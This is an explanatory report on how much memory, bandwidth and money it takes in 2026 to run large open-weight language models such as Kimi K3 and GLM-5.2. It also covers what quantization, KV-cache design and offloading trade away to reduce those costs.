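# The cost of running large open-weight AI models, and what quantization gives up to reduce it

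## Open-weight models and why running them takes so much memory

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its trained parameters, so anyone can download and run it. The best-known examples are large language models, which power chatbots and coding assistants. Some of the largest open-weight models now score close to the best commercial ones, but their files run from hundreds of gigabytes to more than a terabyte, and almost nobody owns a machine that can hold them in memory. The usual remedy is quantization, which stores each parameter with fewer bits so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. The rounding makes the parameters less exact and the model somewhat less capable.

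### Parameters, tokens and inference

A language model is a long calculation that takes in text and predicts what comes next. Its parameters, or weights, are the numbers the calculation multiplies by at each stage. They start as random values, and training adjusts them on a huge amount of text until the predictions are good. After that they stay fixed. An open-weight release consists mostly of files containing these numbers, with a short description of how to use them.

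Text enters the model as tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. The model card (the developer's published description) for Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the largest open release so far, lists a vocabulary of 160,000 tokens. Running a finished model, as opposed to training it, is called inference. Software splits the prompt into tokens and passes them through the model's layers, 93 of them in Kimi K3, each of which performs multiplications with its own parameters. The last stage produces a score for every token in the vocabulary. The software picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the process for the next token, so a 500-token answer ordinarily takes about 500 passes through the model.

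With a commercial chatbot, the parameters stay on the company's computers. The user sends text there and gets an answer back, and the company decides which version of the model replies and how long to keep offering it. Downloaded weights sit on the user's own disk. According to *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)*, a catalogue from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, this lets people run a model on their own infrastructure and customise it by further training. Sebastian Raschka, in *A Few Notable Open-Weight Models This Week*, adds that open weights matter because outsiders can check what developers claim and people can work on private data they would rather not send to a closed lab.

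Developers of open-weight models seldom publish the training data, and their licences differ in what they allow. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, wrote its own licence for Kimi K3, while the Canadian company Cohere allows only non-commercial use of its small Tiny Aya models (Raschka, 2026, *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs*).

### Why memory is the first limit

A dense model, the simplest design, uses every parameter to process each token. The computer therefore has to store all the parameters and read them all again for each token it produces. The usual uncompressed format uses 16 bits, or two bytes, per parameter, so a dense model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 GB, while many laptops have 16 GB of memory.

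Too little memory is a worse problem than a slow processor, because the software has to fetch parameters from disk repeatedly while the model writes, and a disk delivers data far more slowly than memory does. Unsloth's *Kimi K3*, a guide from a company that makes compressed versions of open models, gives the rule of thumb that a machine's memory should roughly equal the size of the model file. With less memory, the model still runs, "just much slower".

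The full-size Kimi K3 takes up 1.56 TB, nearly a hundred times the memory of that 16 GB laptop. At 16 bits per parameter it would need about 5.6 TB, but Moonshot AI trained the model to work with most of its parameters stored in 4 bits and released it that way. Shrinking it further is harder because the released version already includes the easy savings.

### Mixture of experts

Nearly all the largest open releases use a mixture of experts instead of a dense design. Each layer contains many separate blocks of parameters, called experts, and a small component called the router picks a few of them for each token. The software firm IntuitionLabs explains that this allows a model to have a very large total parameter count while needing about as much computation as a much smaller dense model.

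In Kimi K3, all but one of the 93 layers have 896 experts each, and the router picks 16 of them per token. Two shared experts and the rest of the layer process every token. The parameters used to produce any one token are called active parameters, and Kimi K3 has 104 billion of them, a little under 4% of its 2.8 trillion total. Qwen, the model team of the Chinese company Alibaba, reports a similar proportion for its largest open release, Qwen3.8. Its router picks 10 of 512 experts, one shared expert joins them, and 95 billion of the 2.4 trillion parameters are active.

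The other 96% of the parameters must still be available, because the router chooses experts again for every token in every layer, and nobody can tell beforehand which of Kimi K3's roughly 82,000 experts the next token will need. Compared with a dense model of 70 billion parameters, Kimi K3 does about one and a half times the arithmetic per token but takes forty times the storage at the same number of bits per parameter. The computer also reads only the active parameters for each token, so people with modest hardware can run a large model at a bearable speed from slower, cheaper memory if they have enough of it.

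DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, has widened the gap between how much a model stores and how much arithmetic it does. Its V4.1 Flash, released in September 2026, uses 16 billion parameters to write a token and only 8 billion to process a token of the prompt, according to vLLM's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*, a deployment guide from the project behind a widely used program for serving models. That is as little arithmetic as a small model does, but the files come to about 511 GB. Two lookup tables, with 196.6 billion parameters between them, take up nearly two fifths of that. The model fetches a few entries from them for each short run of tokens, which adds hardly any arithmetic. DeepSeek's headline count of 552 billion parameters leaves the tables out, so a buyer who sized a machine from it would buy too little memory. vLLM can move the tables off the accelerators, the specialised chips that do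 most AI computing, and into the server's ordinary memory without changing the model's output, but the server then needs enough ordinary memory to hold them.

### How the largest releases have grown

In 2024, a big open-weight model usually had about 70 billion parameters, like the dense Llama 3 70B that Meta released that April. A determined hobbyist could run a compressed copy on two gaming graphics cards. Meta also released a 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 in July, and DeepSeek released the 671-billion-parameter V3 at the end of the year. The often-quoted jump from 70 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters therefore compares a common size with a record size. The record grew about sevenfold between July 2024 and July 2026, which is still very fast for something that has to fit in a computer's memory.

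Moonshot AI reached a trillion parameters in 2025 with Kimi K2, according to Wency Chen's launch report, *Chinese unicorn Moonshot launches AI model Kimi K2 in red-hot open-source market*. DeepSeek followed with the 1.6-trillion-parameter V4 Pro, which SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard* dates to 24 April 2026. Kimi K3's weights appeared three months later, on 27 July, according to The Decoder's *Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3.8-Max takes on long-horizon AI tasks with 2.4 trillion parameters*.

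Developers have a reason to increase a model's total parameters much faster than its active ones. Between December 2025 and February 2026, the Chinese company Z.ai moved from GLM-4.7, with 355 billion parameters, to GLM-5, with 744 billion. Raschka thinks most of the marked improvement in GLM-5's benchmark results probably came from the doubled size. Yet the active parameters rose only from 32 to 40 billion, mainly because Z.ai increased the number of experts per layer from 160 to 256 but kept the number used for each token the same. A company that serves millions of users spreads the cost of storing the extra experts over all of them, while someone running the model alone at home needs the same storage for one person's questions.

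Not all of the newest releases have grown in size like Kimi K3. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 is hardly bigger than GLM-5, and the Chinese company Tencent chose a similar size for Hy4. Tencent's model card, *Hy4 preview*, describes the first public weights as an early version with known faults. vLLM's *Hy4 preview* gives the model's size as 770 billion parameters, and Artificial Analysis lists it at 774 billion, a difference too small to affect the choice of hardware.

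| Model | Weights available | Total parameters | Active parameters per token | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | Chen |
| GLM-5 | February 2026 | 744 billion | 40 billion | Raschka |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | DeepSeek |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | Moonshot AI |
| Qwen3.8 | August 2026 | 2.4 trillion | 95 billion | Qwen |
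| Hy4 preview | second half of 2026 | 770 billion | 49 billion | vLLM |
| GLM-5.3 | second half of 2026 | 753 billion | 40 billion | Artificial Analysis |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | September 2026 | 552 billion, plus 196 billion in lookup tables | 16 billion | vLLM |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | Artificial Analysis |

Kimi K3.1 Pro is the same size as Kimi K3 because it is Kimi K3 with much more training, as Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* explains. The company promised the weights by 4 November, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirmed their release on the 5th. Chinese companies developed every model in the table, but the French company Mistral also published the weights of a trillion-parameter model, Large 4, at the end of October (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter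 Large 4 model*).

Another very large model may soon join them. On 3 December 2026 the Chinese company MiniMax launched M4, which has 2.74 trillion parameters, 66 billion of them active. TrustList's *MiniMax M4* (2026) notes that MiniMax published no weights at launch but intends to release them once safety evaluations are complete, within weeks if all goes well. Until then, M4 is available only as a commercial service.

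Size alone is a poor guide to quality. On the general index that Artificial Analysis compiles from its own tests, Hy4 scores 327, while Qwen3.8, with three times the parameters, scores 318. However, the top open model on that index, Kimi K3.1 Pro with a score of 341, is also tied for the largest.

### Three ways to use a large open model

People want to run the largest open-weight models because they can compete with leading closed models on some tasks. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests whether a model can complete realistic command-line jobs, Moonshot AI reports 65.7% for its open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro, against 66.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Users can run such a model on their own hardware, rent hardware, or pay for hosted access.

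Owning the hardware gives the most control but is also the most demanding option. Raschka runs Laguna S 2.1, a model with 118 billion parameters, on a DGX Spark, a desktop machine that Nvidia sells for AI work, and finds that it "just barely" fits. Kimi K3 has about 24 times as many parameters. The smallest version that Unsloth has made without, in its judgement, damaging the model is a 594 GB file that needs 610 GB of memory. Unsloth suggests running it on either an Nvidia DGX Station, which is a much larger workstation than the Spark, or a Mac Studio linked to a second machine with 128 GB.

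Renting means paying a cloud company to use its machines, typically by the hour. It removes the purchase price, but the model needs just as much hardware. The default setup in vLLM's guide to the Hy4 preview uses eight of Nvidia's B300 data-centre accelerators, and i-SCOOP's *Kimi K3* reports that Moonshot AI recommends 64 or more accelerators for serving Kimi K3. Moonshot AI's recommendation suits a company with many simultaneous users. A single user can manage with fewer accelerators but still has to rent a powerful server. Both owning and renting count as self-hosting, since the user controls the software and chooses which copy of the weights to load.

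Hosted access is the third route. A company runs the open model and charges by the token, much as closed labs do for theirs. Artificial Analysis lists more than 15 companies that sell Kimi K3.1 Pro this way, and Qwen recommends its own paid service to users who do not want to maintain infrastructure. Users need no special hardware, but their text again goes to an outside company, and the hosted model may differ slightly from the downloadable one. Qwen's hosted version, Qwen3.8-Max, accepts images and up to a million tokens of text by default. The published weights, Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, handle only text, with a limit of about 262,000 tokens unless the user extends it.

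All three routes start from files that are free to download, but that doesn't determine who can use such a model or at what quality.

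## Working out the memory and speed a model needs

A machine's memory capacity and memory bandwidth largely determine whether it can run a given model, and how fast. Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes per second the processor can read from memory. Anyone can work out both answers on paper from the machine's specification before downloading several hundred gigabytes.

### The weights

The weights take up most of the space, and their size follows from one multiplication:

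Size in bytes = parameters × bits per weight ÷ 8

Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would fill 5.6 TB at 16 bits each and 1.4 TB at 4 bits. The released files total 1,561 GB, according to Spheron, a company that rents out cloud accelerators. That is an average of about 4.5 bits per weight (1,561 billion bytes × 8 ÷ 2.8 trillion parameters). The average is above 4 partly because the 4-bit format adds a scaling factor for each small block of weights. It is also higher because Moonshot AI uses that format only for the experts and, as Unsloth notes, keeps everything else in BF16, the usual 16-bit format.

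Dividing file size by parameter count is also the best way to compare compressed files, because their names are imprecise. Unsloth labels its smallest Kimi K3 file "1-bit", but 594 GB spread over 2.8 trillion parameters is about 1.7 bits per weight. Its "2-bit" files average between 2.0 and 2.5. The label refers to the coarsest format in the file, and the parts that rounding damages most are stored with more bits.

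File sizes usually count a gigabyte as a billion bytes, but a computer sold with 512 GB of memory has 512 binary gigabytes (GiB), or about 550 billion bytes. Unsloth's 594 GB file is 553 GiB, about 8% too large for such a machine. Unsloth says it is still investigating whether it can get the file below 512 GiB without damaging the model.

GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, is a quarter of Kimi K3's size. SemiAnalysis' *GLM-5.2 / GLM-5.3* gives the parameter count in the files as 753,329,940,480, while Z.ai's headline figure for the model family is 744 billion. The difference is about the size of one expert layer, and the files include an extra one that the model uses to guess upcoming tokens. GLM-5.2 takes up 1.51 TB at 16 bits per weight and about 424 GB at 4.5 bits.

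This sum is worth doing even when a buying guide has already done it. In *GLM-5.2*, Newkirk (2026) puts a common "4-bit" version at about 476 GB, which works out at 5.1 bits per weight, and suggests running it on a server with two 80 GB A100 accelerators. Together, the accelerators hold 160 GB, about a third of the file.

### The KV cache

A model needs working memory as well as weights. To predict the next token, a conventional model compares the current position with every earlier token in the text, and it does so in every layer. The comparison uses two lists of numbers for each earlier token, a key and a value. Recomputing them at every step would waste a great deal of time, so the software computes them once and stores them in the KV cache. Chavez, in *How to Calculate Hardware Requirements for Running LLMs Locally*, gives its size as:

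KV cache in bytes = 2 × layers × KV heads × head size × tokens × bytes per number

The 2 stands for the key and the value. KV heads are the parallel sets of keys and values that each layer stores, and the head size is how many numbers each key or value contains. Running several conversations at once multiplies the result by the number of conversations.

Llama 3.1 8B, a small dense model, has 32 layers, each with 8 KV heads that store a 128-number key and a 128-number value for every token. At two bytes per number, each token adds 131 KB to the KV cache. The cache takes about 1 GB for 8,000 tokens and 17 GB for 131,000, more than three times the size of the model's weights in a 4-bit file.

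A model with ten times the layers and heads would need an impractically large cache at that rate, so developers have found ways to shrink it. Llama already uses grouped-query attention, in which each group of four query heads shares one set of keys and values. Latent attention, a DeepSeek design that Z.ai also adopted, stores one short compressed list of numbers per token in each layer and computes the keys and values from it. The GLM-5 Team's technical report, *GLM-5* (2026), compares 576 stored numbers per token and layer under latent attention with 2,048 under grouped-query attention. Over GLM-5.2's 78 layers, latent attention takes 90 KB per token, or 94 GB for the full context of about a million tokens. Grouped-query attention would take 335 GB.

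In the GLM-5 Team's first experiments, the model with the smaller cache did worse on all four test sets, scoring 33.5 instead of 38.5 on the coding test HumanEval. The team recovered most of the loss by changing how training updates the attention weights. Latent attention also needs more arithmetic for each token the model generates.

Kimi K3 reduces memory use further by replacing the growing cache in 69 of its 93 layers with Kimi Delta Attention, which keeps a running summary of the text in a fixed-size block and updates it with every token. The other 24 layers use latent attention, so the model can still look up exact details from earlier in the text. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026), from the group behind the serving program SGLang, gives about 27 KB per token for those 24 layers. The running summaries take about 54 MB on each of eight accelerators, or roughly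 430 MB in total, however long the text gets. A million-token conversation therefore needs about 29 GB, less than a third of what GLM-5.2 needs, although Kimi K3 is nearly four times as large.

Operators can halve these figures by storing each cache value in 8 bits instead of 16, as in Nvidia's deployment guide for Kimi K3. vLLM offers 8-bit and 4-bit caches for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

### Overhead and the total

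Running the model also takes memory for the graphics driver, temporary results and the program's buffers. Chavez suggests allowing 1 to 1.5 GB on a single graphics card. Each extra card needs its own allowance, and on a desktop machine the operating system also uses some memory.

Unsloth recommends 15 to 19 GB more memory for Kimi K3 than the size of each model file. With the smallest file, the extra memory is enough for conversations of a few hundred thousand tokens. Someone who wants the full million tokens should plan for about 625 GB instead of the recommended 610 GB.

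A data-centre server with eight of Nvidia's B200 accelerators has 1,536 GB of memory, 25 GB too little to load the full-size Kimi K3. A server with eight B300s has 2,304 GB, which leaves 743 GB free, yet vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) describes the model as barely fitting. Part of the reason is that the usual way of splitting a model across accelerators puts a complete copy of the latent cache on each one, as LMSYS explains. With about 90 GB free per accelerator and 29 GB per million-token conversation, the server can hold at most three such conversations. That is plenty for one person but very few for a company with paying customers. LMSYS has built an alternative that divides the cache among the accelerators, giving the server nearly eight times the capacity.

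### The ceiling on writing speed

To write one token, the processor has to read every active parameter from memory. It cannot finish before the memory has delivered them all, so there is a hard limit:

Tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

GLM-5.2 is usually said to have 40 billion active parameters. Z.ai gave that figure for GLM-5, not GLM-5.2, but the newer model's published configuration supports it. Each token passes through nine experts in each of 75 layers, and each expert has about 38 million parameters, which makes 25.5 billion. Attention adds about 13 billion, and the remaining parts bring the total to almost exactly 40 billion. At 4.5 bits per weight, the hardware has to read 22.5 GB for every token.

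The ceiling then depends on where the weights are:

- Apple's M5 Ultra chip reads its memory at 1.2 TB/s, according to Tom's Hardware's *Apple Mac Studio (M5 Ultra) review*, which allows about 53 tokens per second. The largest version on sale when the review appeared in September 2026 had 256 GB, so the 424 GB file has to wait for the 512 GB version that Apple plans.
- Ordinary desktop memory delivers around 90 GB/s, which allows 4 tokens per second.
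- A fast solid-state disk delivers about 7 GB/s, which allows 0.3, or one token every three seconds.

A dense model of the same size would have to read all 424 GB for each token, so it could not exceed 3 tokens per second even on the M5 Ultra.

Real machines fall well short of the ceiling. Unsloth ran its "1-bit" GLM-5.2 on a Mac Studio with an M3 Ultra chip and 256 GB of memory, and got about 21.6 tokens per second. Chavez lists that chip's memory bandwidth as 800 GB/s. At that bandwidth, the ceiling would be about 62 tokens per second even for the larger 241 GB "2-bit" version, so the Mac reached at most roughly a third of its ceiling. Newkirk, who collected owners' reports instead of testing, gives 3 to 9 tokens per second for the 2-bit version on similar Macs. Unsloth's figure is probably close to a best case, since the company was demonstrating its own file with a single short request.

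One reason for the shortfall is that the average number of bits per weight understates how much the processor reads. Compressed files tend to store attention weights more precisely than experts, and every token needs all the attention weights. By LMSYS's figures, these weights take up about 72 GB in the released Kimi K3. The processor reads more than 100 GB per token, while multiplying 104 billion active parameters by 4.5 bits gives only 58 GB.

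The processor also has to read the KV cache, and on large servers the accelerators spend much of their time waiting for one another. LMSYS first ran Kimi K3 at 44 tokens per second for a single user, then raised that to 113 through software changes alone, mostly by reducing the number of separate steps and the communication between accelerators.

Speculative decoding gets around the limit. A small extra model predicts the next several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass and keeps those consistent with its own predictions. Each pass then yields several tokens instead of one, with no loss of quality. With this method, LMSYS reached about 423 tokens per second on Kimi K3, and vLLM went from 118 to 370. The gain is largest on predictable text. vLLM measured about 4.7 accepted tokens per pass on coding and 2.6 on creative writing.

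Home users may not get the same gain from speculative decoding. On Unsloth's page for its GLM-5.2 files, the user SlavikF reports 4.2 tokens per second on a machine that keeps most of the model in ordinary memory, and 1.4 after turning speculative decoding on. This is probably because each guessed token needs its own set of experts, so checking eight guesses means reading far more data from slow memory, and the reads for wrong guesses are wasted.

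### Reading a long prompt

Before a model can answer, it has to process the prompt, a stage called prefill. Arithmetic usually limits the speed of this stage. All the prompt's tokens are known in advance, so the software can run hundreds or thousands of them through a layer together. The processor reads each weight from memory once for the whole batch and spends most of its time on multiplications. When the model writes its answer, each token depends on the one before, so the processor has to read the weights again for every token.

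Larger batches can speed up prompt processing. *How to Run a One Trillion-Parameter LLM Locally* (AMD, 2026) describes AMD's test of a 375 GB version of Kimi K2.5, a trillion-parameter model, on four linked desktop PCs with 128 GB each. The cluster processed the prompt at 50 tokens per second in batches of 512 and at 101 in batches of 4,096. It generated output at only 8 to 9 tokens per second.

Even a model that reads prompts ten times as fast as it writes can be slow to start answering a long one. AMD's cluster took 40 seconds to start answering a prompt of 4,096 tokens and 239 seconds for one of 16,384. The wait grew sixfold for a fourfold longer prompt because the model has to compare each token with more earlier ones. Newer models reduce this extra work with sparse attention, which compares each token with only the earlier tokens most likely to matter (2,048 of them in GLM-5.2). The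 GLM-5 Team estimates that this cuts the arithmetic for attention by a factor of 1.5 to 2 on long texts, though the model still has to process every prompt token.

Slow prompt processing affects agents most. An agent is a model that carries out a task by calling tools, such as programs that open files or run tests. After each call, the software sends the model the whole history again with the new result at the end. Suppose a coding agent makes 40 calls and its history grows steadily to 100,000 tokens. If the computer processed the full history each time, it would process about 2 million tokens in total, which would take more than five and a half hours at 100 tokens per second.

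Keeping the KV cache between calls avoids this, because the computer then processes only the new tokens. The same agent needs to process only 100,000 tokens, which takes about 17 minutes. Pipeshift's *How to Use and Deploy Kimi K3* reports that Moonshot AI's cache already holds over 90% of the tokens in coding prompts, but that a new installation will start with a lower share.

Kimi K3's design saves memory but makes this reuse harder. The model overwrites its running summaries with each token and can't recover earlier versions from them, so the software has to save copies along the way. vLLM saves one at the end of each prompt, because an agent's next call usually starts by repeating the last prompt. Operators can add more at regular intervals, such as every 32,000 tokens. If the history changes at a point before the last saved copy, the computer has to return to a copy from before the change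 and reprocess everything after that copy.

### Offloading and streaming from disk

When a model doesn't fit in fast memory, the software can keep part of it somewhere slower, which is called offloading. The time per token is then the sum of the times spent reading from each place.

When a model is split between fast and slow memory, the slow memory mostly determines its speed. Consider a PC with 90 GB/s of ordinary memory and an RTX 5090, a gaming graphics card with 32 GB of memory that runs at about 1.8 TB/s. The best plan for GLM-5.2 at 4.5 bits is to put the roughly 10 GB that every token needs on the card and leave the experts that the router chooses from in ordinary memory. For each token, the card takes about 5 milliseconds to read its share, while ordinary memory takes about 140 milliseconds to deliver 12.7 GB of experts. The card raises the maximum speed from 4 tokens per second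 to nearly 7, and an infinitely fast card would barely improve on that.

User reports are consistent with this. SlavikF's machine, with an RTX 5090 and 384 GB of DDR5 memory, generated 4.2 tokens per second with a 3-bit version of GLM-5.2. In TechTechTech's Hacker News thread *GLM-5.2*, the commenter segmondy reports about 6 tokens per second from a 4-bit version, using two older RTX 3090 cards, 512 GB of slower DDR4 and a 32-core server processor. Segmondy expects faster memory to raise that to 9.

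Offloading slows prompt processing even more. SlavikF's machine processed the prompt at 15 tokens per second, probably because a general-purpose processor did most of the arithmetic. At that rate, a 100,000-token prompt would take nearly two hours.

If the model does not fit in ordinary memory either, the computer can read experts from disk as it needs them, which is called streaming experts. This is faster than the simple estimate of 0.3 tokens per second for GLM-5.2, because the parts that every token uses stay in memory, along with as many experts as will fit. Willison (2026) collects examples from hobbyists, including one who ran Kimi K2.5 on an Apple M4 Max with 128 GB of memory at about 1.7 tokens per second and another who ran a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model on an iPhone at 0.6.

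### When a model loads but is too slow to use

Such demonstrations show only that the model loads. Cyrus' *GLM 5.2 local hardware requirements* lists two requirements, enough memory to hold the weights and enough fast memory to do the computation, and notes that people tend to overlook speed.

The speed a model needs depends on the task. People read at roughly five or six tokens per second, so a machine that writes at that rate can just about keep up with a reader in a chat. But most large models now also write a long chain of reasoning before the answer, and in Kimi K3 this can't be turned off. Newkirk puts GLM-5.2's output at about 43,000 tokens per task. The table shows how long each machine would need to write that much, excluding the time to process prompts.

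| Model and machine | Tokens per second | Time to write 43,000 tokens | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3, full-size, 16 GB300 accelerators | 118 | 6 minutes | vLLM |
| GLM-5.2, "1-bit", Mac Studio M3 Ultra with 256 GB | 21.6 | 33 minutes | Unsloth |
| Kimi K2.5, 375 GB file, four linked PCs with 128 GB each | 8.3 | 1.4 hours | AMD |
| GLM-5.2, 4-bit, 512 GB DDR4 and two RTX 3090s | 6 | 2 hours | segmondy |
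| GLM-5.2, 3-bit, 384 GB DDR5 and an RTX 5090 | 4.2 | 2.8 hours | SlavikF |
| Kimi K2.5, experts streamed from disk, M4 Max with 128 GB | 1.7 | 7 hours | Willison |
| Qwen3.5 397B, experts streamed from disk, iPhone | 0.6 | 20 hours | Willison |

These speeds come from single reports by enthusiasts and vendors, mostly using short prompts, and generation slows as the text gets longer. On AMD's cluster, it slowed from 9.5 to 8.3 tokens per second once the conversation reached 8,192 tokens, and from 8.8 to 3.5 with an optimised attention routine switched off.

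A user could leave any of the first five machines working on a single task overnight. An agent that needs dozens of rounds, each with new tool output to process, would be practical on the first machine and perhaps tolerable on the second.

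## What suitable hardware costs and who has it

In late 2026, a server that can hold the full-size Kimi K3 costs about half a million dollars, and a desktop computer that can hold GLM-5.2 at 4.5 bits per weight costs $22,299. A desktop with as much memory cost $9,499 in early 2025. Prices have risen because companies building AI data centres want more memory than manufacturers can make, and people who want a lot of it at home have to compete with them.

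### What each price buys

The table lists the main options. Its last column is based on 4.5 bits per weight, with about a tenth of the memory reserved for the KV cache and overhead. The reserve is larger for laptops, where the operating system also takes several gigabytes.

| Machine | Memory | Memory bandwidth | US price | Largest model it holds at about 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary laptop | 16 GB | 0.1 TB/s | about $1,000 (2025) | 18 billion parameters; Llama 3.1 8B fits easily |
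| One gaming card, RTX 5090 | 32 GB | 1.8 TB/s | $1,999 (launch, January 2025) | 50 billion parameters |
| Small AI desktop, DGX Spark | 128 GB | 0.27 TB/s | $3,999 (launch, October 2025) | 200 billion; Laguna S 2.1 |
| Mac Studio, M5 Ultra | 256 GB | 1.2 TB/s | $10,799 | 400 billion; Qwen3.5 397B |
| Mac Studio, M5 Ultra | 512 GB | 1.2 TB/s | $22,299 | 800 billion; GLM-5.2, Hy4 preview |
| Workstation, Nvidia GB300 | 748 GB | about 7 TB/s for 252 GB, 0.4 TB/s for the rest | $92,887 | 1.2 trillion; Kimi K2 |
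| Server with eight B300s | 2,304 GB | 64 TB/s in total | about $550,000 | Kimi K3, Qwen3.8 |
| Cluster of 64 B300s | 18,432 GB | 512 TB/s in total | at least $4.4 million | Any open model, in several copies |

The first three prices are from 2025, and buyers should expect to pay more now. A 24 GB gaming card, such as the older RTX 3090, holds a model of just under 40 billion parameters.

Gaming cards are fast but have little memory. GLM-5.2 at 4.5 bits per weight would need at least 14 RTX 5090s, which would have cost $28,000 even at the launch price. At full load they would draw about 8 kilowatts, several times what an American household socket can supply.

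The DGX Spark and the Mac Studio avoid this problem with unified memory. The CPU and GPU share a single pool, so nearly all of it can hold a model. The Spark has four times the memory of the gaming card but reads it at less than a sixth of the speed. Apple's largest machine is the cheapest single computer in the table that can hold a model of GLM-5.2's size at 4 bits.

TechRadar's *Apple will now sell you a Mac Studio with 512GB of RAM* lists the fastest M5 Ultra Mac Studio at $6,799 with 96 GB of memory, $10,799 with 256 GB and $22,299 with 512 GB. Two 256 GB machines cost $701 less than one 512 GB machine, but the owner has to split the model between them over a link much slower than the memory.

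A buyer can't tell from a machine's advertised memory alone whether a model will run on it. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said that the company's 816-billion-parameter Muse Spark Open "runs great on new Mac Studios". As TechRadar notes, the model's 4-bit version takes up 493 GB, and Apple's machine learning team says that it won't fit on a single machine once working memory is included. Meta's setup guide calls for two 512 GB machines ($44,598 in total) or four 256 GB machines ($43,196 in total).

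A PC with a large amount of ordinary memory used to be a cheaper option for hobbyists. One example is Segmondy's 512 GB machine, which runs GLM-5.2 at about 6 tokens per second. In *Memory Companies Have Destroyed the Consumer Market*, a GamersNexus article, Burke, Williams and Thang (2026) found 512 GB of server memory that used to cost $4,200 selling for $23,811. That is more than a whole 512 GB Mac Studio costs, and the Mac also reads its memory several times faster. Such a PC now makes sense mainly for people who bought their memory before the price rise.

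Workstations above the Mac Studio cost much more. Supermicro sells one built around Nvidia's GB300 chip for $92,887 before tax, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia GB300 DGX station desktop PC goes on sale for almost $91,100*. It has 252 GB of fast memory on the accelerator and 496 GB of slower memory on the general-purpose processor. Unsloth's 594 GB version of Kimi K3 fits in the combined memory, but 342 GB of it must stay in the slower memory. The machine weighs 88 pounds (40 kg) and needs liquid cooling. TechRadar considers it worthwhile only for organisations that must run trillion-parameter models on site.

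### Servers and clusters for the largest models

A server with eight B300 accelerators is the smallest single Nvidia server that holds the full-size Kimi K3. *NVIDIA HGX B300 (8 GPUs)*, from the hosting company DataPacket, lists its memory bandwidth as 8 TB/s per accelerator. *倒卖B300*, a report by the Chinese magazine Caijing on reselling these servers, puts the US factory price at about $550,000. A year earlier, the reseller Exxact's *TensorEX 8U HGX B300 Server* advertised one from $414,755. The two configurations may differ, so the increase of about a third is only approximate.

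The server costs about $239 per gigabyte of memory, and the 512 GB Mac Studio costs about $44. But the server is cheaper for its bandwidth, at about $8,600 for each terabyte per second compared with about $18,600 for the Mac. Bandwidth lets a machine serve many people at once, so the server is good value for a company with enough customers to keep it busy. A single user would pay for a lot of speed that would mostly go unused.

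Older accelerators are a poor way to reduce the cost. SGLang's documentation gives settings for Kimi K3 on one server with eight B300s, two with eight H200s each, or four with eight H100s each, but the developers had fully verified only two of the B300 setups. Nvidia's deployment guide uses 32 H200s for one of its configurations. A user called local0state reported on Moonshot AI's model page that, on 16 H200s, the model loaded in about 13 minutes and wrote 16.8 tokens per second for a single request. The speed was low partly because the H200 has no circuits for Kimi K3's 4-bit format, so the software has to convert the weights as it runs. A second serving program, vLLM, used so much memory for the weights that it left almost none for the conversation.

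All these setups are minimums. Moonshot AI recommends a "supernode" of 64 or more accelerators, joined by links fast enough for them to work almost as one. Eight B300 servers would supply 64 accelerators for about $4.4 million, but an ordinary network between them would be too slow, so a system that met the recommendation would cost more.

The recommendation is about efficiency. An accelerator works best when it runs many tokens through the same expert at once. Kimi K3 uses so few of its experts for each token that a small group of users rarely sends enough tokens to any one of them. A large cluster can pool requests from thousands of users and give each expert a full batch, as long as the chips can exchange tokens quickly. SGLang's developers reached about 3,000 tokens per second per accelerator in a test with 64 of them, while Local0state's 16 older chips produced 147 tokens per second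 in total for 54 simultaneous requests. The newer chips account for some of that gap, but a handful of users could not come close to 3,000 tokens per second per chip on any hardware.

Smaller models need only a single older server. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K2-Thinking Deployment Guide* lists eight H200s as the smallest unit for running the 4-bit weights of Kimi K2 Thinking, a version of the company's trillion-parameter 2025 model, with 256,000 tokens of context. That server has about 1,130 GB of memory, over 400 GB less than Kimi K3's weights need.

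### The memory shortage

All the machines in the table need dynamic memory chips (DRAM), which AI companies are buying in enormous quantities. Burke and colleagues compared shop prices in September 2026 with those of a year earlier. A 64 GB kit of fast DDR5, the current type of PC memory, had gone from $240 to between $1,300 and $1,400. On average, 32 GB kits of DDR5 cost 363% more, and even kits of the older DDR4 cost 294% more. The price of a typical 2 TB solid-state disk rose less, by 137%, but that still matters to someone who has to store a 1.56 TB download.

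Contract prices, which computer makers pay, rose just as steeply. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* reports that a 16-gigabit (2 GB) DDR5 chip cost $8.70 in October 2025 and $48 in September 2026, or $4.35 and $24 per gigabyte. The research firm Counterpoint estimates that the industry's DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 369% higher than a year earlier, while the quantity shipped grew by only about 4%.

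Data centres first drove up demand for high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast, stacked memory on AI accelerators. Ordinary memory has since become scarce too, partly because AI agents run their tools on conventional servers. Counterpoint found that HBM's share of DRAM revenue fell in the third quarter because revenue from ordinary memory grew faster. A hobbyist buying memory for a PC therefore competes with cloud companies for the same factories' output.

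Burke and colleagues report that memory manufacturers now commit 50% to 70% of their output to between five and 16 of their biggest buyers, under supply agreements of three to five years. Most other buyers compete for the rest. Samsung told investors that it plans to put 60% to 70% of its capacity into long-term contracts.

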